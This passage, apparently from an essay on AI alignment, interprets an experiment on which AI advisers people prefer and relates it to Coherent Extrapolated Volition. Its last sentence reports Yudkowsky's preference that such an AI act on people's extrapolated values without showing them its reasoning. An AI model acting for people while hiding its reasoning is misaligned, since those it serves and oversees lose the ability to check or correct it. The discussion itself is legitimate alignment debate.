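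None of these advisers estimated what a participant would want after learning more. They argued from her present values, and the experiment measured which adviser she preferred, not whether its advice was good for her. The results are therefore evidence about which advisers people accept, and people might dislike an accurate estimate of their extrapolated values. The results do suggest that people may not let an AI act for them just because it agrees with their values. CEV would require much more trust, because the AI would act on values that people don't yet have, and Yudkowsky preferred that it not show them its reasoning.
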